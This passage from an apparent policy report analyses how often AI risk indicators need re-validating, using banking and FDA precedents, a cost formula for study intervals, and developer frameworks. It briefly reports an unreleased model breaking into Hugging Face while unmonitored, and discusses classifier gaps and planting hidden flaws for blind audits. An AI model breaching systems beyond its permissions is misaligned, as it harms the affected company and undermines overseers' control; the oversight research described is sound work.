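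| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Probability if the model is accurate | Probability if losses exceed the estimate on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |

In the yellow zone, the bank can try to persuade its supervisor that the exceptions were bad luck. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty. The rule can require the bank to hold more capital before anyone knows why the model failed. It is also insensitive, since even with 250 observations, a model that understates the frequency of large losses by half stays in the green zone 44% of the time.

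An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for common misbehaviour. Suppose it publishes 90% intervals for the production rates of 20 behaviours before a release. About two rates should fall outside their intervals, and if the errors are independent, five or more should do so only 4% of the time. The developer could commit to lowering its risk thresholds if five rates fall outside their intervals, and to stop using the indicator for release decisions if ten do.

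The errors would probably not be independent, because one software fault can spoil many forecasts. The false alarm rate would therefore be higher than 4%, although a fault that spoils many forecasts is a good reason to stop relying on them. For severe harm there would be no exceptions to count, so the rule would have to use a more common stand-in. The link between that stand-in and the harm could break without adding any exceptions.

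## How often indicators should be validated again

The Basel rule works because a bank learns its actual loss every trading day, so checking the model takes almost no extra work. For most AI risk indicators, someone has to run a study to find out whether a reading still corresponds to the same risk, and the developer has to decide when that study is worth doing.

### Testing again and validating again

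Re-validating an indicator on a new model requires both a new test reading and a new outcome, or a close stand-in for one, to compare it with. In the earlier uplift example, only a human trial could show whether the new model's true uplift was the predicted 2.2 or 3.5.

Current rules mostly require developers to test again. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. It also analyses any model it publicly releases that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed before, and any internal model within 30 days of finding that it poses significantly greater risks. About once a year, a third party reviews Anthropic's "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The closest the policy comes to re-validation is a plan to test Anthropic's auditing methods by having people try to defeat them.

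OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, relies on automated tests before release. OpenAI also considers evidence that takes more work to gather, such as expert testing and outside evaluations, to "validate the findings of evaluations". This can reveal measurement shift, because it compares an automated measurement of an ability with a better one, but not concept shift, because neither measurement is an outcome. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* is about to change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company decided in August that this framework no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

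Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google judges this partly from the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. Google might therefore not reassess a model after a change in training that alters its behaviour without raising those scores, as reinforcement learning did to o3's honesty.

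The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its technical standards for full evaluations include external validity, which means roughly that the results represent the model's behaviour outside the test. This requirement comes closer to re-validation than the companies' frameworks do. But those standards don't apply to the lighter tests that developers run between full assessments. Developers also need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", so they judge for themselves whether the old evidence transfers.

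Three American states have their own laws. California's SB 53, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks and rapid incident reports from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

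| Rule | Trigger | Interval | Check on the indicator itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Planned tests of its auditing methods |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Release, material change or serious incident | Decision on updating the model report every 6 months, framework review every 12 | Costlier measurements of the same abilities |
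| Google, version 3.1 | First external release, then material gains in capability | No fixed interval | Adjustable alert thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice | Market release, or evidence that undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Framework assessment at least every 12 months | External validity, in full evaluations only |
| California, SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Framework review every year | The developer describes how it assesses thresholds |
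| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident, with a report due in 72 hours | Depends on the developer's framework | Depends on the developer's framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None needed for the audit | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Depends on what the auditor examines |

A developer could meet most of these requirements without comparing a test score with an outcome. One reason may be that regulators have no standard method to prescribe. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, still listed the relationship between benchmark scores and real-world capabilities as a research topic in its plans for the following year.

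### What should trigger a study

A fixed deadline guarantees that a study happens, but it can also make the study worse, as Anthropic's earlier policies, all now superseded, show. The first required tests at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's full abilities. The company then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

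Anthropic also used to test again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in method. Its original policy added a safety buffer: tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in compute below the dangerous level. A model that only just passed could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below that level by a factor of 1.5. The buffer depends on knowing how ability will grow with compute. Anthropic later acknowledged that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer, because it could not make confident predictions with its techniques.

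Evaluating a model in response to an event can reveal a risk sooner than evaluating it on a fixed schedule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company ran more evaluations of its Astra model after issuing a warning about it in August, and concluded by 1 September that the model had reached the Critical cyber threshold. A six-month schedule might have delayed that conclusion until the following year.

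An event cannot trigger revalidation if nobody is monitoring for it. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it had underestimated what the model could do. That underestimate therefore prevented the monitoring that could have exposed it. OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the compute bill.

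A fault can also persist without causing an event. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers. Checks every few months would have given Anthropic two or three chances to find it.

| Trigger | Breaks it tends to catch | Breaks it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Gradual changes in users, prompts and safeguards | A sudden break soon after a study |
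| Training compute | Gains from larger training runs | Distillation, better scaffolds, longer reasoning, changes in safety training |
| Release | Changes in weights and training | Changes in use between releases |
| Event, such as an incident or a failed forecast | Breaks that leave visible evidence | Silent failures, and new abilities that nobody has used yet |

Compute is the weakest trigger for revalidation on its own, because many changes that can break the relationship between an indicator and the risk it tracks use little compute. A fixed schedule is most useful as a backup to the other triggers.

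### A simple formula for the interval

How long a developer should wait between full studies depends on the costs of a study and of an unnoticed break. Suppose a study costs c and the developer runs one every T years. Breaks happen at an average rate of λ per year, and each costs L per year until someone notices it.

The studies cost c / T per year. A break occurs, on average, halfway between two studies, so it lasts for T / 2 and costs LT / 2. With λ breaks a year:

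yearly cost = c / T + λLT / 2

The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

−c / T² + λL / 2 = 0  
T = √(2c / λL)

For example, suppose a study costs $1 million, a break happens every two years on average, and an unnoticed break costs $36 million a year. Then c = 1, λ = 0.5 and L = 36, so T = √(2/18), which is a third of a year, or four months.

| Interval | Cost of studies per year | Cost of unnoticed breaks per year | Total |
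|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $6.0 million | $1.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 4 months | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 8 months | $1.5 million | $6.0 million | $7.5 million |
| 12 months | $1.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |

The total rises slowly around its minimum. An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the total by only 25%. Because the ideal length depends on the square root of λ, an estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two, which also raises the total by 25%.

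This tolerance matters because nobody knows λ. A developer that has checked three releases and found no break can rule out only break rates above 63% per release, at 95% confidence. The same square root shortens the best interval between studies as the stakes rise. If an unnoticed break costs $3.6 billion a year, the best interval is 12 days, and no human trial can run that often. A schedule of studies therefore can't be the main protection against catastrophic harm.

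The formula makes several other assumptions:

- Breaks arrive at random and at a steady rate.
- Each study is instant and detects any break.
- An unnoticed break does harm at a constant rate, which stops as soon as a study finds it.
- The developer can express the harm in the same units as the cost of a study.

The easiest assumption to relax is that a study always detects an existing break. If a study detects one with probability p, and the developer tries again after each miss, the average delay grows from T / 2 to T × (1/p − 1/2). The earlier forecast test with three older models had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the break in the example. With that probability, the best interval falls to less than two months and the yearly cost more than doubles, to $13.4 million. Spending money on more powerful studies can therefore be better than spending it on more frequent ones.

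### When releases come faster than studies

If a study lasts D years, a break goes unnoticed for T / 2 + D years on average, which adds λLD to the yearly cost. With a three-month study, the extra cost in the example is 0.5 × 36 × 0.25 = $4.5 million, so the total rises from $6 million to $10.5 million. The new term does not depend on T, so the best interval is still four months, and running studies more often does not reduce the extra cost. The developer can reduce it only by finishing studies faster or protecting itself while it waits.

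If new models cause the breaks, they also happen at releases rather than evenly over time. At four releases a year, one break every two years means one release in eight breaks the relationship. Suppose a study takes seven months and the developer always studies the newest model available. When the study ends, two newer models are out, and the chance that neither broke the relationship is (7/8)², or 77%. Just before the next study ends, the last validated model is four releases old, and the chance that the relationship still holds is 59%.

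Outside reviews already lag behind new models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) assessed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By the time the review came out, METR had already published an evaluation of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

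The previous review had similar timing. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic's report covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but the company had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview in April.

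Such reviews are still useful because they can improve the next assessment. But they can't be a condition for releasing each model unless the developer is willing to wait for them.

### Cheap checks and full studies

A developer that can't complete a full study for every release can run quick checks on all of them and save full studies for when they are most likely to find a problem. OpenAI described a similar approach in April 2025, saying it had built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside expert-led "deep dives". To re-validate indicators, the deep dives would also have to compare the automated scores with outcomes.

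The cheap checks would include rerunning anchor questions on an old model, comparing indicators that should agree, and comparing forecasts of common misbehaviour with the first weeks of real use. The developer would commit in advance to a full study if any of the following happened:

- A cheap check failed.
- The new model scored outside the range of the validated models.
- The developer introduced a new training method, or changed what its graders reward.
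- The model gained new tools, a much larger token budget or a new group of users.
- A serious incident occurred that the indicator had not predicted.
- The maximum interval since the last full study ran out.

Whether this saves money depends on how many breaks the cheap checks catch. Suppose each check costs $50,000, there are four releases a year, and false alarms lead to one full study every two years. If the cheap checks catch a share h of breaks immediately, only the rest go undetected until a scheduled study, so λ in the formula becomes λ(1 − h).

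| Share of breaks caught by cheap checks | Interval between scheduled studies | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No cheap checks | 4.0 months | $6.0 million |
| 25% | 4.6 months | $6.0 million |
| 50% | 5.7 months | $5.2 million |
| 75% | 8.0 months | $4.1 million |

In this example, the lightweight checks must catch about a quarter of breaks to be worth the effort and false alarms. They may catch that many when the cause is faulty test software or a change in a model's ordinary behaviour. They are unlikely to when the cause is a new ability that existing questions don't cover, so a developer shouldn't lengthen the interval for a cyber or biological indicator just because its anchor questions look stable.

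### Wider margins and expiry dates

While a full study is under way, the developer can lower its threshold in case the indicator no longer tracks the risk. Google's alert thresholds are similarly cautious, since they should flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google can test more often or adjust the thresholds. It can also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level. This update is reasonable if the judgement uses better evidence than the original score, but otherwise it removes the warning without showing that the model is safe.

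The right margin depends on how large an error the developer wants to cover. Under the invented rule used earlier, log-odds = −8 + 0.06 × score, the threshold was 50. If the developer allows for risk 1.5 times as high as the formula predicts, which was the median error in OpenAI's replay study, the threshold falls to about 43. If the developer allows for a factor of 16, which was the error in OpenAI's forecast for non-violent wrongdoing, it falls to about 4. The older models in the example scored between 10 and 50, so all of them would need extra safeguards. The indicator would then no longer affect the decision, which may be appropriate when its error could be that large.

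A validation can also have an expiry date. If breaks happen at a rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With λ at 0.5, that chance reaches 20% after about five months. A developer that accepts at most a 20% chance that the relationship has broken would let the validation expire then and use the stricter threshold instead.

Developers already state some conditions of this sort. OpenAI documents reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risk may no longer hold. In a 2025 report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A stated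 scope is useful when a developer can tell that a model falls outside it, but an expiry date also covers changes that nobody notices. The fallback has to be automatic, or a developer under commercial pressure can extend the date.

### Rules from banks and medical devices

In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked US banks to review every model at least once a year. The review had to establish whether the model was working as intended and whether the existing validation was still sufficient, but it did not have to repeat the full validation. The guidance also asked banks to validate material changes to a model, and it called full validation at some fixed interval good practice.

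In a full validation, the bank examined whether the model's design made sense, monitored whether it still worked as conditions changed, and compared its predictions with actual outcomes. People who had not built the model and did not depend on it were to do much of this work. If they found serious deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until it had fixed them.

An AI developer could adopt most of this directly. Each indicator would have an owner, a record of the models and uses it was validated for, and a reviewer from outside the team that trains the models. But the annual interval would be far too long, since several model generations may appear within a year.

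The FDA also deals with medical software that changes after approval. Its 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans lets a manufacturer submit a plan with its original application. The plan has three parts:

- A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

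Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

For an AI indicator, such a plan might cover new fine-tuning with the same kinds of data, the same graders and the same tools. The old validation would still apply if the anchor scores stayed within a stated range and the model's production rates fell within their forecast intervals. A new stage of reinforcement learning or access to a new tool would fall outside the plan and require a full study. A "minor version", for which Vaccaro and colleagues proposed predicting uplift from benchmarks, could then be defined as one whose changes the plan covers.

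The FDA's approach works best for changes that a manufacturer can describe in advance. AI developers often don't know what a training run will change, as when training accidentally put pressure on written reasoning. A plan can list the permitted changes to the training recipe, but it also needs tests that could reveal unexpected changes in the model.

### Testers' time, money and access

Reported testing conditions suit the lighter level of this scheme much better than the full one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits.

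METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) describes a preliminary assessment that relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests. Ten days is enough to run anchor questions and look for inconsistencies, but not to run a human trial. The benchmark scores don't replace such a trial, because none of them measures an outcome.

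Better tests are also getting more expensive. An evaluation company told Axios that a harder cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Buying 40 of them, the number of exercises in Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of running the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities involved in AI research are becoming harder to measure too. If the cost of a study and the rate of breaks both double, the interval formula gives the same best interval but twice the yearly cost.

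Access to data may limit re-validation more than money does. Full re-validation requires production data that usually only the developer has. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the company's report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

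A more thorough arrangement gives outside researchers access to a company's internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up research inside the company, which is much closer to an outcome than a test score is. But Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers therefore can't use the study to check a published benchmark against real acceleration. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would work inside OpenAI. Embedded assessors could start a study during training instead of a few days before release, which would shorten the delay that more frequent studies can't reduce.

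### When nobody can observe the outcome

The most serious objection to any schedule is that re-validation requires observed outcomes, and the worst harms have none. In the formula, p, the chance that a study detects a break, is then close to zero, so the studies cost money and rarely find one. They may also do harm if a recent date on a validation report makes people trust a number that nobody has been able to check.

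Banks face a milder version of this problem with loans that take years to default. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should still eventually compare long-range predictions with outcomes, but they should also track early warning measures from soon after they start using a model. For AI, the equivalents are human trials on safe substitute tasks, attacks on realistic simulated networks and counts of attempted misuse. These can show changes in some of the steps between ability and harm, even if the harm itself remains unobserved.

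Testers can also create the outcome themselves by training a model to have a hidden flaw. They then give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is and record whether the usual indicators reveal it. Repeating this on each new generation would test whether the indicators still detect that type of flaw. It would not show how common such flaws are in normally trained models, or whether a flaw that arose by itself would be equally easy to find.

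If none of these substitutes is convincing, the objection is correct, and validating more often won't help. An expiry date can still help because it doesn't depend on detecting when the indicator stops being valid. Once the date passes, the developer stops treating a low score as evidence of low risk and has to justify the release by its safeguards or by limits on what the model can access.
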